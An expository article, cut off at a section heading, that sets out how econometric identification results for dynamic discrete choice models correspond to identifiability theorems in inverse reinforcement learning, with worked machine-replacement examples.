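# How econometric identification results and inverse reinforcement learning identifiability theorems correspond

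## The model that both fields use

Dynamic discrete choice estimation and inverse reinforcement learning both infer what a decision maker wants from a record of what the decision maker did. Economists have developed the first since the 1980s to study decisions such as when a firm replaces its equipment. Computer scientists have developed the second since the late 1990s, mostly to train machines from demonstrations. Both methods try to recover a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. Both fields have also proved theorems about whether unlimited data on behaviour would determine the reward, a question that econometricians call identification and machine learning researchers call identifiability. The theorems are comparable because the two fields, despite separate origins, arrived at nearly the same model of behaviour, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in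 their survey of both literatures, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### A sequential decision problem

In each period, the decision maker in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P_a(s′|s). This is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Economists also call the reward a flow payoff or utility. The discount factor β (γ in most machine learning papers) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on next period's value. The transition probabilities and the discount factor make up the environment.

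The decision maker maximizes the expected sum of present and discounted future rewards. The value V(s) is the largest such sum attainable from state s, and it satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max_a Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ P_a(s′|s) V(s′).

The choice-specific value Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that the action leads to. Because β is below 1, exactly one V solves the equation.

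In the running example, an owner has a machine that is either good or worn. Each period, the owner keeps the machine or replaces it. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Decision | Reward this period | State next period |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | 2 | good or worn, with probability ½ each |
| Keep a worn machine | 0.5 | worn |
| Replace, in either state | −1 | good |

Solving Bellman's equation gives V(good) = 10.69 and V(worn) = 8.62. With a worn machine, replacing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10.69 = 8.62 and keeping is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.62 = 8.26. The owner therefore replaces every worn machine and keeps every good one. In general, unless actions tie for the highest Q in a state, a strict optimizer takes the action with the highest Q on every visit to that state.

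### Taste shocks

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied ten years of decisions by Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. If mileage is the only state, the optimal rule is to replace an engine once it passes a fixed mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Shum's *Lecture notes* give the example of two buses that both stand at 20,000 miles, where Zurcher replaces the engine in only one. A threshold rule cannot account for both decisions. Rust called this problem statistical degeneracy. A deterministic rule gives any deviation probability zero, so the data contradict the model at every parameter value.

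Even if a decision maker did follow such a rule, an observer would learn only that the chosen action is at least as good as the others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward satisfies this condition.

Rust assumed that each action carries a taste shock ε(a), which Zurcher sees and the statistician does not, so the action's full reward is r(s,a) + ε(a). He rejected the alternative of attaching a random error to the predicted action as internally inconsistent, because it describes an optimizer who then departs from the optimum at random. In Rust's model, Zurcher's choice is deterministic given the state and the shocks. An observer who sees only the state sees choice probabilities π(a|s), which machine learning researchers call the policy. In a footnote, Rust described the exercise as the "inverse" of the usual problem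 of computing an optimal replacement strategy, a decade before computer scientists began to write about inverse reinforcement learning.

The solution stays manageable under an assumption that Rust called conditional independence. Today's shocks do not affect the next state or, given that state, the next shocks. The value of the future therefore does not depend on today's shocks, so Q(s,a) depends only on the state and action. Rust conceded that the assumption is strong.

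A distribution for the shocks completes the model. The usual choice is the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−(x − δ))) at unit scale. Its mean is δ + 0.577, so setting δ = −0.577 centres the shocks on zero. The reason for choosing it is a piece of algebra. Let the shocks be independent across actions, and write q_a for Q(s,a) + δ, the location of the full value of action a. The probability that the best of these values is at most x is the product

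Π_a exp(−exp(−(x − q_a))) = exp(−exp(−x) Σ_a exp(q_a)),

which is again a Gumbel distribution function, now with location log Σ_a exp(q_a). Adding 0.577 to get the mean cancels δ. If V(s) now stands for the value of a state before the shocks arrive, it follows that

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ P_a(s′|s) V(s′).

This is the soft Bellman equation. The maximum in Bellman's equation has given way to a log-sum-exp, a smooth function which exceeds the maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The choice probabilities follow from a theorem in Rust's paper: the probability of an action is the derivative of the expected maximum with respect to that action's value. Differentiating the log-sum-exp gives

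π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

Economists call this rule the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it the softmax. With β = 0, it reduces to Daniel McFadden's static logit model, which Rust built on.

In the machine example, the soft Bellman equation gives V(good) = 13.54 and V(worn) = 11.89. The owner now replaces 9.5 per cent of good machines and 49.8 per cent of worn ones. Both values are higher than before because the owner can exploit favourable shocks.

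### The entropy bonus

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived the same kind of recursion from information theory, without hidden shocks. They supposed that a modeller knows certain average features of the observed behaviour and wants a policy that reproduces them. Many policies do, so they choose the one with the greatest causal entropy, which means its actions are as unpredictable as the constraints allow, given only the information available at the time of each action. They proved that this choice minimizes the worst-case loss from wrong predictions. The solution has a log-sum-exp where Bellman's equation has a maximum, and replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum gives the ordinary algorithm for computing an optimal policy.

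In that paper the horizon was finite, and entropy was the modeller's criterion for choosing among policies. Later work moved entropy into the decision maker's objective. In Cao and colleagues' version, the decision maker collects r(s,a) plus a bonus proportional to the entropy H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

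With a bonus of weight one, the decision maker in state s solves

max over π of Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)], subject to Σ_a π(a|s) = 1.

The first-order condition is Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. So π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax rule. Under this rule, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) for every action. The maximized value is therefore the same log-sum-exp, which gives the original soft Bellman equation.

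### One set of equations, two interpretations

The same reward, discount factor and transitions therefore produce the same values and choice probabilities under either formulation. Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, established this for the infinite horizon and credited the finite-horizon case to Stefano Ermon and colleagues (2015). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives both derivations and concludes that no one can distinguish the two formulations from records of states and actions alone.

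The two models coincide because the entropy bonus in inverse reinforcement learning equals the expected shock to the chosen action in the econometric model, where the shock is the part of the reward that the observer cannot see. A decision maker with Gumbel shocks chooses an action only when its shock is favourable enough, and the average shock, given that the decision maker has chosen action a, is −log π(a|s). Rarer choices therefore have larger average shocks. In the example, an owner who replaces a good machine has on average a private reason worth 2.35 in units of reward. Averaging −log π(a|s) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities, gives the entropy.

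The match is specific to the Gumbel distribution. Mai and Jaillet show that for general random rewards, other concave functions of the choice probabilities replace entropy. In *Extreme Q-Learning*, Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) state a converse, that independent additive shocks must be Gumbel if they produce softmax choices. They remark that these results from economics had remained largely unknown in reinforcement learning.

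The two stories are not equally plausible as descriptions of a person. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own decision rule, as opposed to the rewards it brings. They mention one defence, due to Matejka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information about the options, but that result covers a single choice and does not extend directly to a sequence of choices. A literal entropy bonus makes sense for a robot whose designer wants it to keep exploring. The choice of story does not affect identification, which depends only on the equations.

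### What choices can reveal

Suppose the observer has watched long enough to know every choice and transition probability exactly. Cao and colleagues note that observed frequencies converge to both if the decision maker can get from any state to any other. More data would not resolve anything that is still unknown at that point.

Two rewards are observationally equivalent in an environment if they produce the same choice probabilities there. The reward is identified, or point identified, if only one reward satisfies the stated assumptions and fits the choice probabilities. It is partially identified if more than one does but the data rule out others. These terms also apply to anything computed from the reward, such as a difference between two rewards or a prediction. Such quantities can be identified even when the reward is not.

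A count shows the size of the problem. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so only |S|(|A| − 1) of them are free. The difference is |S|: one number per state stays undetermined. The softmax rule shows where the gap arises, because

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Choices reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not the absolute value of either. Adding actions does not help, because each one adds as many unknown rewards as observed probabilities. The machine example has four unknown rewards but only two free probabilities. Rust's computations used a grid of 90 points, and with two actions, a fully flexible reward on that grid would have 180 unknowns and only 90 free probabilities. Rust avoided this problem by assuming a cost function with a few parameters.

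Counting unknowns is only a heuristic, but it gives the right answer here. Economists proved this in work published between 1993 and 2002, and machine learning researchers know the same freedom in choosing the reward as potential shaping. For example, the reward can be set to the logarithm of each choice probability, a construction that Rawat and Rust use as a warning.

| State and action | Choice probability | True reward | Rival reward, log π(a\|s) |
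|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 90.5% | 2 | −0.10 |
| Good, replace | 9.5% | −1 | −2.35 |
| Worn, keep | 50.2% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Worn, replace | 49.8% | −1 | −0.70 |

Under the rival reward, V = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation because the probabilities in each state sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero. Q then equals the reward, and the softmax rule returns the original probabilities. The one-period rewards for keeping a worn machine have opposite signs in the two columns, yet no amount of data from this environment can distinguish the two rewards.

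### Why the reward matters

Either column predicts the owner's behaviour correctly in the same environment. The predictions differ if a better lubricant cuts the chance that a good machine wears out from one half to one tenth. Under the true reward, the owner then replaces 67 per cent of worn machines, up from 50, because a new machine lasts longer. Under the rival reward, V = 0 solves the equation whatever the transitions are, so the predicted behaviour does not change.

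Economists know this danger as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument. Decision rules are optimal responses to circumstances, so a policy that changes the circumstances also changes the rules, and a rule estimated before the policy predicts behavior poorly after it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been among the world's highest and had varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut from past data. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and computed what would happen under other tax rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could raise most citizens' welfare and total revenue from cars while reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

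Machine learning researchers often start from a different need. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize a given reward, but for many tasks nobody can write down a suitable one, so inverse reinforcement learning infers it from demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Any observationally equivalent reward is enough for an agent that only has to copy its demonstrator under unchanged conditions, but not for one that must act under different conditions, which is why Cao and colleagues cite Lucas. Some applied work combines both motives. *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (Ermon and colleagues, 2015) treats the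 movements of East African herders as an inverse reinforcement learning problem to simulate how they would respond to changes in resources.

### Standing assumptions

Three assumptions hold from here on unless a later section relaxes them. The first is that the observer knows the discount factor. An owner who often replaces worn machines may care a lot about the future or may lose a lot by running a worn machine today, and the observer cannot tell which from the choices alone.

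The observer also knows that the taste shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale one, independent across actions and over time. Fixing the scale only sets the units, since doubling the scale and every reward together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A different mean would shift all values equally, so it wouldn't affect choices either. The substantive assumption is independence over time, which would fail if a hidden defect affected the same bus month after month.

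Finally, the decision maker's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong identifying assumption. If the owner in the example overestimates how fast machines wear out, an observer who uses the true rate will attribute the effects of that mistake to the owner's reward.

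## 1987 to 2002: economists show that rewards are not identified

Rust could estimate Harold Zurcher's costs because his assumptions had already removed half of the unknowns. For an engine with x miles on it, he set the rewards to

r(x, keep) = −c(x) and r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0),

where c(x) is the expected monthly cost of running the engine and RC is the cost of a replacement. RC does not depend on the mileage of the engine that comes out. Rust also set c(0) to zero, since adding a constant to every reward leaves choices unchanged and only the rise in costs with mileage can show up in behaviour. On his 90-point grid, that leaves 89 values of c plus RC, as many unknowns as free choice probabilities.

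The restrictions do their work at zero miles. Keeping and replacing a brand-new engine lead to the same future, so the two choice-specific values differ only by RC, and the softmax rule gives

RC = log [π(keep|0) / π(replace|0)].

The other 89 probabilities then determine c. But Zurcher never replaced a new engine in the four groups of buses that Rust used for estimation (the earliest replacement came at 121,300 miles), so the observed odds of keeping one are infinite. Rust obtained a finite RC by assuming a shape for c, such as a straight line. His linear estimate for the four groups together, 9.76 in units of the shock scale, implies that Zurcher would replace about one new engine in 17,000 each month, a rate extrapolated from much older engines.

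Rust also tested the assumption that today's shocks do not affect tomorrow's. He added the previous month's decision to the model as an explanatory variable, which should have no effect if the assumption holds. He detected no effect in one group of buses, but a clear effect in the other three groups combined. He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses explained it.

The shape of c also determined the discount factor. Rust compared a nearly perfectly patient Zurcher with one who ignores the future. The table gives the log-likelihood for the four groups combined, where a higher value means a better fit.

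| Assumed running cost c(x) | β = 0.9999 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Quadratic | −297.94 | −299.33 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any function | −261.64 | −261.64 |

Rust rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher was myopic when he assumed a linear cost, but the two discount factors fit equally well when he left the cost unrestricted. He concluded in a footnote that nobody can infer β without prior knowledge of the reward. He still judged the patient model more plausible because, under the linear specification, a myopic Zurcher's running costs would have to rise about 27 times as fast with mileage as a patient Zurcher's.

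### A machine that is new or old

A simpler example than the good-or-worn machine shows the problem with round numbers. This machine is either new or old. Next period it is old if the owner keeps it and new if the owner replaces it. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| Decision | Reward if new | Reward if old | State next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | −1 | old |
| Replace | −2 | −3 | new |

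An old machine costs 1 more to run than a new one. It also costs 1 more to replace, perhaps because it has less scrap value. Each action therefore earns 1 less in the old state than in the new one, and the next state depends only on the action, so V(old) = V(new) − 1. The advantage of keeping over replacing is then the same in both states:

Q(s, keep) − Q(s, replace) = 2 + 0.9 × [V(old) − V(new)] = 2 − 0.9 = 1.1.

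The owner replaces the machine with probability 1/(1 + e^1.1) = 0.25, whether it is new or old. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives V(new) = −6.13 and V(old) = −7.13.

### From choice probabilities to value differences

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how far an observer can get without assuming anything about the reward. If the distribution of the taste shocks is known, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the choice-specific values in that state. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, write this inversion as

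Q(s,a) = Q(s,J) + q_a(π(·|s)),

where J is a reference action that the researcher picks and the function q_a depends only on the shock distribution. For Gumbel shocks, q_a is the log ratio that the softmax rule gives. In the example, log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1, which is the true advantage of keeping.

The inferred advantage depends on the assumed distribution of the shocks. If the difference between the two shocks were normal, with the same variance as under the Gumbel assumption, the same replacement rate of 25 per cent would imply an advantage of 1.22.

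The softmax rule also makes V(s) − Q(s,a) equal to −log π(a|s). Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, interpret this gap as the expected loss from committing to action a before seeing the shocks. The loss is larger for a rare action because the owner would usually have preferred something else. In the example, it is 1.39 for replacing and 0.29 for keeping.

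The inversion recovers values, which mix today's reward with everything that follows. The remaining task is to separate the two.

### The nonidentification results

Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, showed that behaviour alone cannot identify the reward, because a broad class of changes to it leaves the solution of an infinite-horizon problem intact. For any function f of the state, one can add f(s) to the reward of each action in state s and subtract the discount factor β times the expected value of f in the next state. This raises Q(s,a) by f(s) for every action in state s, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between their Q-values do not change.

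In the example, suppose the owner receives an extra 1 whenever the machine is old and loses 0.9 for any action that leads to an old machine. The reward for keeping the machine becomes −0.9 and the reward for replacing it becomes −2, whether the machine is new or old. Although age no longer affects the rewards, the owner still replaces the machine a quarter of the time in both states.

Rust proved that the reward is not identified, but Magnac and Thesmar note that his proof assumed there were no taste shocks, so it did not cover their model. The proof also did not show which rewards produce the same behaviour, as Arcidiacono and Miller point out, or measure how far the reward was from being identified.

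Magnac and Thesmar measured it. They worked with two periods and treated four things as unknown besides the rewards of the other actions:

- the discount factor β
- the distribution of the taste shocks
- the reference action's reward in each state today
- the reference action's value in each state next period

Their Proposition 2 shows that if a researcher fixes all four, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choice probabilities. If the researcher fixes them differently, some other set of rewards fits equally well, so the data carry no information about the four items. The proof computes the rewards from the choice probabilities by combining the Hotz–Miller inversion with Bellman's equation.

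In the extreme case, β can be set to 0, because any dynamic model is observationally equivalent to a static one. Magnac and Thesmar credit this result to Charles Manski's 1993 article on dynamic choices in social settings. The static model uses the dynamic model's choice-specific values as its one-period rewards. In the example, an owner who ignores the future and earns (−6.41, −7.41) from keeping and (−7.51, −8.51) from replacing makes the same choices as the patient owner. Rust's unrestricted cost function was flexible enough to include future values in this way, which is why his two discount factors fitted equally well.

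Rewards are even harder to identify when decision makers differ in persistent ways that the researcher cannot observe. Magnac and Thesmar considered a population with two permanent types that the researcher cannot tell apart. Even with β and the shock distribution fixed, the researcher can assume almost any behaviour for one type and still fit the data, because the data contain only the average over both types.

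Arcidiacono and Miller warn that the two-period result does not carry over to longer horizons without an assumption about the reference action's future value, which depends on later decisions. In a stationary problem with an infinite horizon, specifying the reference action's reward in every state is enough, because that reward also determines the action's future value.

### The matrix form

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, put the infinite-horizon result in a form that later work on both sides can use. Stack each function of the state into a vector with one entry per state, so that r_a holds the rewards of action a, π_a its choice probabilities and V the values. P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. Bellman's equation reads Q_a = r_a + βP_aV, and the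 softmax rule reads Q_a = V + log π_a. Equating the two gives

r_a = log π_a + (I − βP_a)V.

Every reward that fits the choices has this form, and any vector V put into the right-hand side gives rewards that reproduce the choice probabilities. The log-probability reward for the good-or-worn machine is the case V = 0. V(s) is therefore the one number per state that the observer lacks.

Fixing the reward of the reference action J supplies those numbers. For a = J the equation can be solved for V:

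V = (I − βP_J)^(-1) (r_J − log π_J).

The inverse exists because β is below 1 and each row of P_J sums to one. The formula is a discounted sum of the reward of J plus −log π_J, along the path on which the decision maker always takes action J. The term −log π_J is the loss that the decision maker avoids by staying free to choose. Kang derives the same V as the only solution of a Bellman-like equation in which −log π_J replaces the reward.

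Substituting V into the equation for any other action gives

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a,

where A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_J)^(-1) and b_a = log π_a − A_a log π_J.

The matrix A_a depends only on the environment, while b_a also depends on the choice probabilities. A researcher can compute both from data without knowing any reward, so the only free term is r_J. Kalouptsidi and colleagues add that fixing r_J is one of several ways to identify the rewards, since any |S| linearly independent restrictions on them are enough.

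In the example, let replacing be the reference action. With the states in the order new, old, the matrices are

| Matrix | Row for new | Row for old |
|---|---|---|
| I − 0.9 P_keep | (1, −0.9) | (0, 0.1) |
| (I − 0.9 P_replace)^(-1) | (10, 0) | (9, 1) |
| A_keep, their product | (1.9, −0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |

Both entries of b_keep equal 1.1. Inserting the true replacement rewards of −2 and −3 returns the true rewards for keeping:

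- new: 1.9 × (−2) − 0.9 × (−3) + 1.1 = 0
- old: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−3) + 1.1 = −1

### Why differences are identified only in a static model

In a static model, choices reveal the difference between two rewards even though they do not reveal either level. It is tempting to carry this over and suppose that a dynamic model also leaves only the levels open. Magnac and Thesmar showed that it does not, and the matrix form gives the reason. Subtracting r_J from both sides leads to

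r_a − r_J = b_a + β(P_J − P_a)(I − βP_J)^(-1) r_J.

When β = 0, the last term vanishes and b_a reduces to the log ratio of the choice probabilities, so the difference is identified. When β > 0, the difference depends on the unknown r_J. An owner who keeps a machine today gives up having a new one tomorrow. The value of what the owner gives up depends on how the rewards from a new machine compare with those from an old one, and choices within a state don't reveal this.

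In the example, the last term is 0.9 in both states. The true difference between keeping and replacing is 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, but an observer who sets the replacement reward to zero finds 1.1.

The term vanishes in two special cases even when the decision maker cares about the future. In one, both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, as with Rust's brand-new engine. In the other, the reference action earns the same reward in every state, so that reward adds the same amount to every future.

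Magnac and Thesmar proved that, in general, the data still identify the difference in value between two plans, given β and the shock distribution. Under the first plan, the decision maker takes action a now and the reference action next period. Under the second, the decision maker takes the reference action both times. Behaviour after that is optimal under both plans. For an owner with a new machine, keeping it and then replacing it earns 0 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.7, while replacing twice earns −2 − 0.9 × 2 = −3.8. Both plans end with a new machine, so later rewards don't affect the difference of 1.1. If replacement rewards are instead zero and keeping rewards are 1.1, the first plan earns 1.1 and the second earns 0, so the difference is still 1.1.

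### Absorbing states and terminal dates

Applied work often assumes that the problem ends. Magnac and Thesmar examined two versions of this assumption and found that neither is enough to identify the rewards.

An absorbing state is one that the decision maker never leaves. For instance, an owner who sells the machine and goes out of business has no more choices to make. But the sale price may depend on the machine's condition at the time, so there may still be one unknown amount for each state.

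A terminal date fails for a related reason. Suppose the machine passes to a buyer after one last decision, at prices the researcher knows. The future value is then known, so the last decision works like a static choice and reveals the difference in reward between keeping and replacing in each state. One period earlier, the owner has to compare facing that last decision with a new machine to facing it with an old one. The difference in value depends on how the reward for replacing a new machine compares with the reward for replacing an old one, which the last decision does not reveal. If rewards may change from period to period, the researcher has to fix the reference action's reward at every date. Magnac and Thesmar had more success with exclusion restrictions, which can identify the discount factor.

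### What a reference action assumes

The usual choice is r_J = 0 in every state. For the new-or-old machine, this gives rewards of (1.1, 1.1) for keeping. The fit is perfect, but the rise in running cost with age has disappeared. Other assumptions about replacement fit equally well:

| Assumed reward for replacing (new, old) | Resulting reward for keeping (new, old) | Running cost as the machine ages |
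|---|---|---|
| −2, −3 (true) | 0, −1 | rises by 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 | constant |
| −2, −2 | −0.9, −0.9 | constant |
| −3, −2 | −2.8, −1.8 | falls by 1 |

In this example, the owner replaces new and old machines equally often, so the estimated change in running cost with age always equals the assumed change in replacement cost. A researcher who reports that running costs do not rise with age would only be restating the assumption that replacement costs do not rise with age.

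The error in the second row comes from assuming that the reference action's reward is constant across states when it is not. The level of that constant does not matter, because each row of A_a sums to one, so adding a constant to the reference action's reward in every state adds the same constant to all other rewards. If replacement cost the same at every age, setting that cost to zero would shift the whole reward function and distort no comparison. Rust makes the same assumption, and his restrictions, applied to this machine, give a replacement cost of 1.1 and running costs of zero at both ages.

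Kang calls the fixed reference reward a normalization, not a restriction. This is right for behaviour in one environment, because for any choice probabilities between zero and one, some reward with that fixed reference fits them. It is misleading if the estimates are interpreted as costs. Kang also says that Rust specified the payoff from replacing a bus engine in advance. Rust in fact estimated that payoff, and fixed only the running cost of a new engine and the assumption that the payoff does not depend on mileage. *Identification and Anchors*, in the documentation for the econirl software, is more cautious. It explains that a wrong reference reward still yields a reward function consistent with the observed choices, so goodness of fit cannot reveal the mistake.

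Outside evidence can sometimes show whether an assumption about rewards is correct. In models of market entry and exit, researchers commonly set either the scrap value of a departing firm, the cost of entry or the fixed cost of operating to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider this difficult to justify, because data on entry costs and scrap values are extremely rare. Shipping is an exception because shipyards and demolition yards quote prices. Kalouptsidi's earlier work with those prices found that scrap values vary dramatically with the state of the market. Setting them to zero makes entry look less attractive than it is, so the entry cost estimated from firms' decisions to enter is too low and can even be negative. These errors affect some predictions but not others, and economists began to work out which ones after 2002.

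## 1998 to 2010: machine learning meets the same ambiguity

In 1998, eleven years after Rust's bus study, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could infer a reward function by watching an agent act. Such a method might reveal the rewards that drive people and animals, which nobody can observe directly. The problem became known as inverse reinforcement learning.

Cao and colleagues note that Russell already saw that the problem was ill-posed, because even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. They trace the question back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and to Thomas Sargent, who studied a dynamic version in economics in 1978, using firms' demand for labour.

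### The shaping theorem

The first precise result in machine learning came from work on a different problem, how to speed up learning when rewards are rare. Engineers do this by adding bonuses for progress, a practice known as reward shaping, but a badly chosen bonus changes what the agent learns to do. Suppose the owner of the new-or-old machine receives a bonus each time he replaces an old machine with a new one, and pays nothing when the new one ages. If the bonus is large enough, he will let machines age so that he can collect it again.

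Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses are safe. Let F(s,a,s′) be the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. Their theorem has two parts:

- If F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state, the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus, whatever the transitions and the original reward.
- For any other F, there are some transitions and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

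The function Φ is the potential. The first part holds because the discounted bonuses along any path cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total depends only on the starting state, so no choice of actions can change it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting, where the bonuses around any cycle must sum to zero. The owner's replacement bonus violates this condition.

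The theorem covers only additions to the reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### All dynamics or the observed dynamics

Averaged over the next state, the bonus for action a is γP_aΦ − Φ, or −(I − γP_a)Φ. This is the transformation from Rust's 1994 proof with the sign reversed, because Rust adds the function to the value of each state and the machine learning convention subtracts it. Both conventions describe the same set of changes, since the function is arbitrary. From here on, Φ has Rust's sign, so a potential adds (I − βP_a)Φ to the reward of action a and Φ to the value.

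The two fields made different claims about this formula. Economists took the transitions in the data as fixed and asked which rewards would produce the same behaviour. Ng and colleagues asked which bonuses leave the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, which matters to an engineer who doesn't know the transitions in advance.

In a single environment, many other reward changes also leave a strict optimizer's policy unchanged. The owner of the good-or-worn machine replaces every worn one, so cutting the reward for keeping a worn machine from 0.5 to −100 does not affect the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping cannot produce this change. The change would matter only under different transitions, for example if replacement machines arrived already worn. The owner would then keep a worn machine under the original reward, but pay for a useless replacement every period under the altered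 one. This is why Cao and colleagues remark that shaping does not describe all the rewards behind an optimal policy when the transitions are fixed, though they proved in 2021 that it does under softmax choice.

The guarantee "for all dynamics" also holds only when the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Averaging the bonus over the observed transitions, to get a reward for each state and action, removes the guarantee. Rawat and Rust point out that such a reward generally predicts different behaviour under new transitions.

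The new-or-old machine shows the difference. The potential used earlier, 1 for an old machine and 0 for a new one, made its rewards the same at both ages. The altered reward for keeping a new machine subtracts 0.9 because keeping it always leads to an old one. Suppose better maintenance means that half of the new machines the owner keeps stay new. A bonus tied to the next state would subtract 0.9 only when the machine ages, and the owner would behave as under the true reward, replacing 21 per cent of new machines and 34 per cent of old ones. The recorded reward still subtracts 0.9 whenever a new machine is kept, and predicts that the owner will replace 25 per cent of machines at both ages.

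### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. In their basic case, the reward depends only on the state, so it can be written as a vector R. The symbol a₁ denotes the action the policy takes in each state.

Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from Bellman's equation. Following the policy forever is worth V = (I − γP_a₁)^(-1) R. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so a₁ is optimal if and only if it leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average, which means P_a₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives

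(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

This is one linear inequality for each state and alternative action. If all of them are strict, the policy is the only optimal one.

Every constant reward, including all zeros, satisfies the weak inequalities. The strict inequalities exclude constant rewards but still don't identify a unique reward, because if R satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of R, however small.

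A reward that depends only on the state cannot include a replacement cost. In the good-or-worn example, it would have to be constant, since an owner who preferred good machines and could replace them for free would replace the good ones too. If the reward may depend on the action, the condition becomes Q(s,a₁) ≥ Q(s,a). For an owner who keeps good machines and replaces worn ones, this reduces to

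r(good, replace) ≤ 0.1 V(good) and r(worn, keep) ≤ 0.1 V(worn),

because each of these actions leaves the owner in the same state next period. Suppose an observer somehow knows the true rewards for the two actions that the owner takes, 2 for keeping a good machine and −1 for replacing a worn one. Then V(good) = 10.69 and V(worn) = 8.62. Replacing a good machine could still earn anything up to 1.07, and keeping a worn one anything up to 0.86. The true rewards are −1 and 0.5.

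Choice probabilities are more informative. With taste shocks, the softmax rule lets an observer calculate the gap between two actions' Q-values from their probabilities, so each inequality becomes an equality. An observer who knows the same two rewards can now solve for the other two, which are −1 and 0.5. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because it implies that the owner replaces half of all machines in either condition. If no rewards are known, the equalities leave one free number per state, while the strict inequalities leave all |S||A| rewards free to move at least a little.

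The extra information comes from how often the owner departs from the most common action, which shows how much worse the alternative is. But the observer can infer this only by assuming a distribution for the shocks. Ng and Russell's inequalities need no such assumption, though they require exactly optimal behaviour.

Ng and Russell still had to pick one reward from this large set. Cao and colleagues describe their solution as a linear programme that chooses the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The programme needs a limit on the size of rewards, since doubling them all doubles the margin. If rewards for the good-or-worn machine may range from −2 to 2, the programme assigns 2 to the observed action in each state and −2 to the other. That reward reproduces the policy, but it implies the owner gains as much from replacing a worn machine as from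 running a good one.

Other researchers proposed different selection rules over the following decade. *Offline Inverse RL*, a later paper that lists several of them, concludes that the ambiguity held back the theory of inverse reinforcement learning for a long time.

### Why imitation did not need the true reward

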